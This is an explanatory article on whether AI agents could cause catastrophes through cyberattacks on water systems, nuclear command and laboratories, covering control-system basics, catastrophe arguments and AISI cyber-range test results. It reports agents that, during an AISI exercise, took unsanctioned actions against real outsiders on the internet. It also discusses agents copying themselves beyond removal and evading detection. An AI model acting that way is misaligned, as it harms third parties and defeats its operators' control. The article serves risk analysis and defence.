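# AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear command, water systems and biological laboratories

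## Control systems, AI agents and what counts as a large-scale crisis

An AI-driven cyberattack is a break-in to a computer network in which an AI agent does much or all of the work. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, equipped with tools. It plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little or no human help. Break-ins usually result in stolen or locked data. But some computers run pumps, fans and weapons, and an attacker who controlled them could in principle cut off a city's water, weaken the barriers around dangerous organisms in a laboratory, or interfere with the orders that govern nuclear weapons.

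To cause a large-scale crisis, an AI agent must first get into the network. It must then use that access to change the physical process, for example by stopping pumps, and that change must go on to harm very many people. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so evidence that agents can break into networks is not evidence that they can cause a crisis.

### The computers that run machines

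Office IT handles information such as email, payroll and customer records. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines operational technology (OT) in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. OT includes factory controls, building ventilation and electronic door locks.

In a simple water system, a pump fills a hilltop tank that supplies a town, and the water level has to stay within a range, for example between three and five metres. A sensor in the tank measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. The PLC compares the reading with its set points, the levels at which it is programmed to act. It starts the pump when the level falls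 to three metres and stops it when the level reaches five. The pump changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats, which can go on for weeks without anyone intervening. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input.

A radio or telephone link carries the readings to a central computer, where the operator can view them, change a set point or start the pump directly. Lahlou's *System Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)*, a 2002 fact sheet for small American water systems, recommended this arrangement largely because it saves labour and driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency was then evaluating a version in which one qualified operator would run several small plants from a single computer. This would save work, but it would also put several towns' water under the control of one computer, and the operator would know the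 state of each tank only through its sensor, its PLC and the link.

OT also stays in service longer than office equipment and is harder to update. Offices replace their computers every three to five years and can restart a faulty one with little disruption. NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, and operators may be unable to restart it while the process is running. They have to plan outages days or weeks ahead and test every software change first, so security updates arrive late or never. UK NCSC (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writing with agencies from six other countries, warns that out-of-date products raise the risk of severe incidents even from attackers of low skill. Unfamiliar equipment presumably hinders some attackers too. Much of it runs unusual or custom-made software, and NIST stresses that control networks call for different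 skills from office ones, so someone who is good at breaking into office networks may not know how to attack a pumping station.

### What stands between a network and a machine

A control loop can fail without an attack, for example when a sensor sticks and the pump keeps running. Hazardous plants therefore have a safety system, a separate control or mechanical device that brings the process to a safe state when it passes set limits. On the water tank, this could be an overflow pipe. In chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities, it is typically a second set of sensors, logic and valves, often independent of the main controls so that one keeps working if the other fails. Designers once kept safety systems completely separate from the main controls. According to NIST, some modern safety systems exchange information with the main controls, which gives operators a fuller picture of the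 plant but makes the safety system less independent.

Segmentation stops an attack earlier by dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the others. An intruder on a computer in the billing office, for example, should not be able to reach the pumps. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, advises operators to group machines that are equally critical and face similar threats, and to control what passes between the groups. It rates divisions that exist only in network settings as "minimally effective" but accepts them as a stopgap.

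The extreme form is the air gap, where a network has no connection to any other. OT networks were once normally air-gapped, but ASD's ACSC (2025) describes them as now linked to business systems, outside suppliers and cloud services. NIST judges that relying on air gaps is no longer enough. Even with a genuine air gap, staff still have to carry data across it on removable media such as memory sticks. The 2026 Australian guidance lists infected media and missed security updates among the risks of running in isolation.

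That guidance also distinguishes physical separation from isolation, which the word "isolated" often blurs. Physical separation means that the OT network shares no active equipment with other networks. Isolation means that it can disconnect and keep operating alone. A utility could own every cable and switch in its control network and still depend on an outside service that it would lose when it disconnected. Saying that a facility "is not on the internet" therefore does not establish that it could operate alone.

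When staff cannot trust the computers at all, their only option is manual fallback, which means running the facility by hand. For the tank, a person reads a gauge and works a switch. The UK NCSC asks operators whether they have a clear and tested procedure for manual fallback. How bad an incident gets depends a good deal on how long staff could keep this up, and at how many sites at once.

### The stages of an intrusion

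Intruders seldom reach their goal in one step. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides an intrusion into seven stages, which it calls the Cyber Kill Chain: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objective. The early stages are preparation and approach. Exploitation gives the attacker a foothold, a first working access inside the target's network; the two stages after it serve to keep and direct that access; and the last covers whatever the attacker came for. (The sixth stage refers to the attacker's link to the computers under attack. It has nothing to do with nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which nuclear weapons are ordered used or kept unused.)

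The model is uneven when applied to physical harm. Six of its stages cover getting into a system and staying there, while a single stage covers both copying a customer list and stopping a city's pumps. Stopping the pumps requires knowledge of the process and a way past safety systems and people who can see that something is wrong. Attackers have managed this, but there are few recorded cases.

Each additional stage also makes an attack more likely to fail. If an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of seven independent stages, the chance of completing all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%.

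### What an AI agent adds

Attackers have automated parts of their work for decades. An ordinary hacking tool does one job when a person starts it, and the person then reads the result and decides what to do next. An AI agent makes many of those decisions itself. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, says agents add the ability to use other tools, plan with memory and retries, and act on real systems. Koch calls the effect "attack compression", meaning that an intrusion takes less time, skill, money or coordination than before, without any new type of attack. Koch is an independent researcher who synthesized published reports and ran no experiments, so the paper is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

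Repeated attempts can turn an unreliable attack into a likely success. If each attempt has a one in twenty chance of working, the probability that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. A human team would grow tired or expensive long before the fiftieth. But attempts on the same network are not fully independent, since they tend to fail for the same reason, and each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice. Results from cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which people practise or measure attacks, are mixed. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) performed inconsistently from one run to the next, which favours repetition, but they also set off decoys and left warning signs when the network had defences.

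Parallel work and low cost are easier to measure. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professionals look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers, with the university's consent. The researchers' own agent system ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.8 on average. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. It also reported more false weaknesses than the professionals did, and these take time to check. The models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but capability probably still depends on the whole agent and not just the model. The same language model outscored half of the professionals with one set of supporting software and none of them with another.

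The low cost of automated attacks matters most for who gets attacked. A skilled team that costs thousands of dollars a day will pick targets that repay the expense. Koch expects that being uninteresting will no longer protect smaller organisations, because automated campaigns can include them along with everyone else. Koch has ordinary companies in mind, but a small-town water utility also fits this description.

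### A scale of severity

The word "catastrophic" is used loosely in this debate. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that AI agents built for military hacking could cause a catastrophe. It uses the American jurist Richard Posner's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers events that have a low or unknown probability but would "inflict enormous losses often having a large non-monetary component". Posner's definition sets no threshold, so one has to be inferred from his examples. He places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, towards the lower end of the scale, and large asteroid strikes, pandemics and global warming higher up. Nearly all the cyberattacks that newspapers call catastrophic would fall short of that standard.

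The number of deaths alone is a crude measure of a crisis's scale. It also helps to consider how long the harm lasts, how many sites it affects, and whether the state keeps control of events. The divisions below are unofficial working conventions.

| | Local outage | Regional emergency | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None or a few | Up to thousands | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Duration | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Months or years, or permanent damage |
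| Sites | One | Many in one region, or several services that depend on each other | Many regions at once, or one site whose harm spreads |
| State control | Normal | Under strain, but the government directs relief | The government cannot direct the response, or loses control of its weapons |
| Example | A town's pumps stop and staff run them by hand | A blackout also halts water treatment across a region | A nuclear exchange, or a pandemic that began with a laboratory escape |

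The gap between the second and third columns is wide. An event that killed 20,000 people would be among the worst disasters in most countries' histories, but Posner's examples don't show which column it belongs in.

The four measures can also give different results, and how they differ depends on the kind of target. Water systems are many and separate, so a catastrophe there would require many lasting failures. An incident at a single laboratory or a single mistaken launch might meet Posner's standard. Electricity falls between these cases because so many other systems depend on it. NIST describes how the loss of one communications network could set off failures across a power grid, and how the resulting blackout could affect refineries, pipelines and water treatment. Duration matters a great deal in all these cases. For example, most towns can get through a day without running water, but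 a month without it would be far more serious.

### Three kinds of actor

States are the most skilled and patient attackers. ASD's ACSC reports that state-sponsored hackers routinely enter critical infrastructure, either to spy or to prepare to disrupt it in a later crisis or war. Intrusions made to prepare for disruption may have no visible effect for years, because the state is holding the access in reserve and has reasons not to use it, most obviously the risk of retaliation.

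Criminals mostly want money. They steal data or lock up computers and demand payment, which works best when the victim can still pay, so any mass harm they caused would more likely be accidental than planned. Terrorists intend mass harm but have lacked the means to cause it. If agents do reduce the skill and cost of an intrusion, the change could matter most for this group. Politically motivated hackers fall between these two groups, and UK NCSC notes that they already target exposed OT opportunistically. In 2002, Lahlou thought a disgruntled employee was a more likely attacker than any terrorist, and insiders still don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

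The newest kind of actor is an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises an international expert report that also separates such agents from human attackers, classifying cyberattacks as malicious use by people and loss of control as a malfunction. Loss of control here means that an agent acts in a way its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop.

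The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example. AISI staff gave several models a hacking exercise on cyber ranges, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The testers had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the models' misuse filters, and they found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agents to target outsiders. The agents were trying to finish the exercise, and some of the instructions wrongly implied that it had no solution within the rules.

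Whether this was loss of control depends on whether the time is counted from when the activity began or from when it was discovered. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but it had begun on 25 July. An agent of this kind also has no grievance to address and no homeland to threaten with retaliation, so deterrence is of little use except against the people who run it.

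The kinds can also mix. A state may pass its tools to a less disciplined proxy group, or a military may build an agent for sabotage and then lose track of it. Dubber and Lazar worry most about the last case, in which a state's weapon acts without orders.

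## The argument that AI cyber agents could cause a catastrophe

People who warn of an AI-driven cyber catastrophe seldom lay out every step of their reasoning. Put in order, it comes to five premises:

1. AI agents can carry out whole intrusions, or soon will.
2. Someone will direct such agents at systems on which many lives depend, or an agent will attack them without orders.
3. Agents can reach the computers that control those systems.
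4. Control of those computers is enough to cause mass harm.
5. Defenders will not stop the attack in time.

All five have to hold for the same attack. Most writers argue at length for one or two and assume the rest, most often that mass harm would follow.

### The case from military agents

Dubber and Lazar gave the fullest version of this argument in June 2025. They think AI safety researchers overlooked the danger because they were mostly worried about a future superintelligence, and military AI ethicists overlooked it because they were mostly worried about armed robots. They liken a robot escaping its operators to an industrial accident, because the robot would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software needs no resupply.

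Dubber and Lazar went through the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain to show that agents can do the work, and found AI tools that could handle the first six alone or nearly so. The tools were weakest at the last stage, in which the agent decides what to do with its access. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent, but they thought the remaining work was mostly fitting existing parts together. Experts at a July 2025 roundtable were more cautious. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), agents at that time succeeded half the time on software tasks of about an hour and did worse on longer ones. Agents have improved a great deal since, so this part of the case is stronger now than when Dubber and Lazar made it. Still, the six stages they found nearly automated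 all come before any physical effect.

Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why a state would build such an agent. The first is coercion. A government that can threaten another country's electricity, fuel and water has a bargaining tool, and they expect states to design their agents for those targets. The second is automatic retaliation. They borrow the term "dead hand" from plans for nuclear forces that would strike back even after an enemy had killed the country's leaders. A "cyber dead hand" would retaliate through computer networks, which might appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar also expect rivalry to push states into fielding agents before fully testing them.

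Coercion gives a state a reason to want the weapon, but it is a weaker explanation for a catastrophe, because a government that hopes to bargain with a threat needs to keep control of it. A dead hand is more worrying because it is designed to retaliate when nobody can give or withhold permission. But it only deters an enemy who knows about it, and Dubber and Lazar point out in their discussion of arms control that revealing a cyber weapon's methods destroys much of its value, since the target can then fix the flaws. A state could announce a retaliatory agent and keep the details secret, but its rivals might not believe it. Dubber and Lazar don't name any state that has built one.

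Dubber and Lazar's most distinctive claim is that an AI agent could be hard to remove once control of it is lost. A model running in one data centre is easy to switch off, but if it has copied itself through networks in many countries, seizing one machine achieves little, and defenders can't be sure they have found every copy. An agent could also divide its work among distant machines and keep spares, so that the rest carried on when some failed. They think removing it completely could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They concede that a model scattered in this way would be slow and hard to coordinate, and in 2025 they thought such a model was a few years away.

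If they are right, the harm could last much longer, because operators who restored a system might face the same attacker again. But an agent would still have to reach a city's pumps and work out how to stop them, and being hard to remove from the internet doesn't help with either.

### Three objections and the replies

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections to their case. The first is that agents are too fragile. Large models mishandle unfamiliar situations and an adversary can deceive them, so an unsupervised agent might stall or attack the wrong target. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier to interpret than a battlefield, because network traffic follows set rules and comes with labels. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (self-spreading programs) from 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt.

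This is a good reply for office networks but a much weaker one for OT, where the agent has to work out the state of a tank or a pump from sensor readings. That is close to the kind of interpretation an agent supposedly doesn't need in cyberspace. The two worms also did mostly financial damage, far below Posner's standard for a catastrophe. They are better evidence for loss of control, because the Federation of American Scientists notes that both may have spread much further than their makers intended. Dubber and Lazar themselves accept that the fragility objection "cannot be dismissed".

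Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders might not notice the agent, even though copying a large model produces a lot of traffic. They cite several breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone raised the alarm, and they expect a well-made agent to copy itself in full only where it finds enough spare computing power.

The comparison with data theft is imperfect because a thief is done once the data is copied out, whereas an agent has to keep running on powerful hardware that somebody owns and pays for. If the agent keeps only a few full copies of itself, defenders have fewer to find, which weakens the claim that nobody could get rid of it. The argument still supports the more modest claim that an agent could probably last a long time in some of the many networks with poor monitoring.

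The third objection is that states could ban these weapons, as they have limited the spread of nuclear ones. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and the secrecy they depend on makes inspection difficult. Code can also leak, as it did when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which criminals soon obtained. A ban might even make defenders complacent.

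These are reasons to think that some actors would evade a ban, but they don't show that a ban would be useless. Dubber and Lazar themselves say that states have the strongest motives and the most resources to build such agents, and treaties bind states. They also ask governments not to give these agents to proxy groups, a promise that would be about as hard to verify as a ban.

### Other routes to the same conclusion

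Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a different route to mass harm, in which a cyberattack leads to war. They say that cyberattacks that physically damage critical infrastructure are rare, partly because the victim may answer with military force. If AI helped attackers to hide, more of them might take the risk, and a victim might retaliate against the wrong country. The resulting war could kill many people even if the cyberattack itself did not. They also think that cyberattacks could destroy power grids and water systems, but their example is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which was serious but fell far short of destroying it. More than 200,000 people lost power for several hours.

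They also have an example of someone directing an agent at humanity as a whole. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned the model into an agent with instructions that included "destroy humanity". The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted on social media, but it could not hack computers or carry out a long plan. The episode is evidence that someone will give such an order, if only as a stunt. It doesn't show whether an agent could carry the order out, and agents are now far more capable.

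In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who only wants money and lacks a state's resources. Like Koch, they expect agents to make small targets worth attacking, and argue that this holds even if most attempts fail. As a hypothetical example, a $5 attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $20,000 is worth making because it brings in $20 on average.

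This is a strong argument that agents will attack many more systems, including neglected ones. It is a much weaker argument that they will cause mass harm, which would not increase the profits of the attacker that Zhuo and colleagues describe. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable found that criminals had been slow to change their methods because the old ones were still profitable. Zhuo and colleagues reply that attackers usually adopt automation quickly once it cuts their costs, even when it is unreliable.

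The two groups also differ on defence. Zhuo and colleagues cite Potter and colleagues (2025) for the view that agents will help attackers more than defenders. Some roundtable participants expected defenders to fix software flaws faster than attackers could find them, but thought that people would remain easy to deceive. Faster fixes would help a utility only once it installed them, which OT operators often can't do quickly.

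Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, builds on Dubber and Lazar and sketches a path from a model that can hack, to an attack, to damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and international conflict. Chin defines catastrophe as something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, but does not show how damaged infrastructure would lead to either.

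### What former officials expect

In February 2026 the news site Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Axios' newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) has the fullest record of their answers. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, compared the possible effect to "several nuclear bombs" and spoke of paralysing a whole country. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale was coming, perhaps within one year or five.

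Paul Nakasone, who used to lead the NSA and US Cyber Command, described an accident in which a non-state group using a second-rate model loses control of its agents, and they attack critical infrastructure. He thought they would probably hit something poorly protected, such as water or food. Axios' companion article, *The Big One*, instead paraphrases him as describing a state that has already broken into food and water systems and then causes an outage by mistake. The first account is the better guide to what he meant because the newsletter quotes him directly. Both versions are plausible, though, and the second doesn't require the agent to find its own way in.

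The experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that AI would give leaders false confidence and make them more willing to push "the Big Red Button".

Others expected less dramatic attacks. Jen Easterly, who led the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, expected familiar tactics with more autonomy. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expected attackers to choose one industry or a few targets, since using their best methods on everything would waste them. If Mandia is right, attackers are unlikely to deliberately cause simultaneous failures across many regions, though an agent that had escaped control might not limit its targets in this way.

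These people have spent years dealing with real intrusions, and their views on who attacks and why should be taken seriously. But Axios had asked them to imagine the worst, and most of what they imagined (blackouts in several cities, hospitals offline) would be a regional emergency rather than a catastrophe. More recently, Wilson (2026), in *The AI cyber threat is already here*, reports a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. But Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told Wilson that the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine", though worse than most people realise.

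### Who names nuclear weapons, water and laboratories

The argument has the most explicit support for water systems. Dubber and Lazar, Hendrycks and colleagues, Nakasone and Mandia all name them, meaning supply and treatment systems in general more than reservoirs. They point out that water is essential and often badly protected, which are good reasons to expect attacks, but none of them estimates how many people an attack would kill.

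Several writers mention nuclear weapons, but they worry about different dangers. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests that an AI-enabled cyberattack might trigger the release of nuclear weapons. It considers cyberattacks unlikely to threaten humanity's existence on their own, so its worst cases also involve some other weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues are more concerned that governments will automate launch decisions. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. An automated system might have passed the warning on. The incident is a reason to fear false alarms, which an intruder could conceivably cause, but it did not involve hacking.

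Dubber and Lazar set the nuclear case aside, noting that nuclear-armed states have said publicly that they want to keep AI out of launch authority, and that physical controls and human overrides can limit the danger. These points address the risk of automated launches better than the risk of hacking, because an intruder could feed false information to a human commander even if AI had no authority over the weapons.

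Of the three targets, laboratories have the least evidence that a cyberattack on them could cause a catastrophe. The biological danger in these works is usually a weapon that someone makes with AI's help. 80,000 Hours does link this danger to hacking, since a group might break into a network to steal the information it needs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that almost every AI leader Axios asked in private named a deadly pathogen as the greatest worry, because AI might help someone create one. An attack on a laboratory's ventilation or doors that lets an existing organism escape is a separate scenario and needs its own evidence.

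### Multiplying the steps

Neither Dubber and Lazar nor Chin assigns probabilities to the five premises, but invented numbers can show how much the conclusion depends on those probabilities. Suppose that, for a given attack, each premise has a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. At 90% each, it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. Two people who disagree fairly mildly about every premise could therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of almost 20.

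The 3% applies to one attack. If fifty attacks each had that chance, and their outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>)<sup>50</sup>, or about 80%. But repeated attacks raise the probability only when failure is a matter of luck. An agent that fails to get into one utility can try another. If taking over a town's pumps doesn't kill many people, because staff can run them by hand, a thousand successful intrusions won't change that. Suppose retries make intrusion and access to the controls practically certain, and the 50% on each of the other three premises reflects uncertainty about fixed facts. The probability of at least one catastrophe then stays at 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5%, however many attacks there are.

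The premises also depend on one another. For example, there might be an even chance that agents turn out to be extremely capable, with each premise 90% likely to hold if they do and 10% likely if they don't. Each premise would still have a 50% chance on its own, but the chance that all five hold would be about 30%, ten times the earlier figure, because they all depend on how capable agents are. Dependence can also lower the probability. States are the most able attackers but have the most to fear from retaliation, while terrorists want mass harm but have lacked the skill. If ability and willingness seldom go together, the true figure could be well below 3%.

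The number of steps is itself partly arbitrary. Dividing the same scenario into ten steps at 50% each would give a probability of 0.1%, which is a good reason to distrust any small number produced this way. A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. An attack that could not cause one through water systems might still cause one through a mistaken nuclear launch.

A team from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 researchers about 24 risks from AI. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that respondents saw a 21% chance that one category, covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, would cause a catastrophe within five years. That category includes chemical and biological weapons, so the figure is not an estimate for hacking alone. The survey also counted any loss above $100 billion as catastrophic. NotPetya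 cost about $10 billion, so a worm ten times as costly would roughly reach that threshold even if it killed no one.

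## How well AI agents break into computer networks in tests

The premise that AI agents can carry out whole intrusions is the easiest of the five to test, because researchers can build a network, have an agent attack it and count how often it succeeds. Much of the most detailed public evidence comes from AISI, which builds cyber ranges that imitate the office networks of ordinary companies. No pumps or weapons depend on these networks, so the tests measure only how well agents get into a system and spread through it.

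### Measuring skill by the length of a task

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's method. Models attempt a set of self-contained hacking problems, each of which requires finding and exploiting a weakness in a target. To set the problems' lengths, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

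Models tend to succeed less often on longer problems. A model's time horizon is the problem length at which its success rate falls to a chosen threshold, which AISI sets at 80%. A model that solves 80% of half-hour problems and 50% of two-hour problems has a time horizon of 30 minutes at the 80% threshold and two hours at the 50% threshold, so figures from different organisations are comparable only if they use the same threshold. The 80% threshold is better suited to an intrusion in which many steps must all work, though 50% might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

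AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps results comparable between older and newer models, but the results understate what newer models could do with more tokens. Under these conditions, AISI put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow in two years to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

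Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend, largely because its problems were too short. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and AISI had timed few people on any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Its success rate therefore hardly falls as problems get longer over the range tested, and nobody can say with confidence at what length it would drop to 80%. When AISI removed the token cap, success rates rose so high that it could not calculate time horizons.

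The earlier trend is better supported. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. This agreement supports the estimate, but both organisations use set tasks that are tidier than a real company's network, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

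### The Last Ones

Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025, but separate problems don't measure whether a model can combine many skills over hours or days, as it must to take over a network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore also reports on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first surveying the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

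In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, which is more than halfway. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

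The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement because each version made only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The newer version also completed AISI's industrial range, which the older one had failed to do, and this is stronger evidence that it had improved.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing a chain of 32 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each one with probability 0.3<sup>1/32</sup>, or 96.3%, to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them, so these figures are not estimates of the models' actual reliability. But they help to explain how models can go from never completing a range to completing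 it often within a few months.

Agents also do better when they can use more tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the cap in its time-horizon tests, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

The Last Ones was an easy target, however. AISI had deliberately left a route through the network, and the agents started with access to the network. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access.

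### Zero Energy

AISI built its next major test to remove some of these advantages. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security and no planted route. According to the accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a network that experts had designed to be secure. The range's builders used threat modelling, in which engineers work through the ways an attacker might get in, and had experts review the design.

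The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK NCSC helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. It signs or encrypts its internal traffic, has a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and runs automated protection software. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research section but gave them no instructions on how to do it.

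AISI knew that The Last Ones had a solution. It had not planted one in Zero Energy, so an agent might have spent its whole budget looking for a route that did not exist. If every model had failed, AISI could not easily have told whether the agents were too weak or the network was secure.

AISI tested three OpenAI models, all released between July and November 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
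|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

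Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects to some news coverage that contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range, because this compares building a test with passing it. Comparing prices is more useful. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester, $168 would buy less than three hours of work. The $168 covers only the use of the model, but even several times that would be a small expense for a criminal group.

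GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this one network. If its true success rate there were as low as 78%, it would have had only about a one in twenty chance of succeeding every time. The result is much weaker evidence about networks in general, because all twelve runs used the same machines with the same weaknesses. Running the agent once on each of twelve different networks would have been more informative.

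How the agents succeeded may matter as much as their score. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Koch expected agents to make intrusions faster and cheaper without adding any new type of attack. Zero Energy suggests that agents can now also devise techniques for the specific network they are attacking, which would make a list of known weaknesses less useful to defenders.

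The change was also strikingly fast, though GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may make it look faster than it was. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A model that nearly reaches a solution also scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress.

### From Zero Energy to real companies

AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. These are the refusal training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with attacks. The results therefore measure what the models can do, and the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra should be much less likely to help with an attack. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. Zero Energy did not address how well those safeguards hold up against a determined attacker.

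AISI misconfigured the network, which let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The agents still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as if they already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore good evidence that they could go from limited access to control of a protected section, but poor evidence that they could have got in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

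The error undermines the result less because attackers have long gained footholds by deceiving employees. Once the agents had the equivalent of a foothold, they reached the research section despite the network's segmentation.

Other features of the range also made it easier than a well-run network. AISI had turned off one built-in protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Its size could have made it easier or harder to attack, since a small network gives an agent less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit. Internet access was off throughout, unlike in the July test, where AISI reported that some agents acted against outsiders.

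The most important omission is a security team. Automated software was running, but no person or AI system investigated warnings or shut the intruder out. Zero Energy therefore cannot show whether an agent would avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. Agents gave themselves away in *AgentCyberRange*, and a more recent evaluation also suggests that hiding is their weak point. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Astra's average success rate was 100% at simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion tests, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

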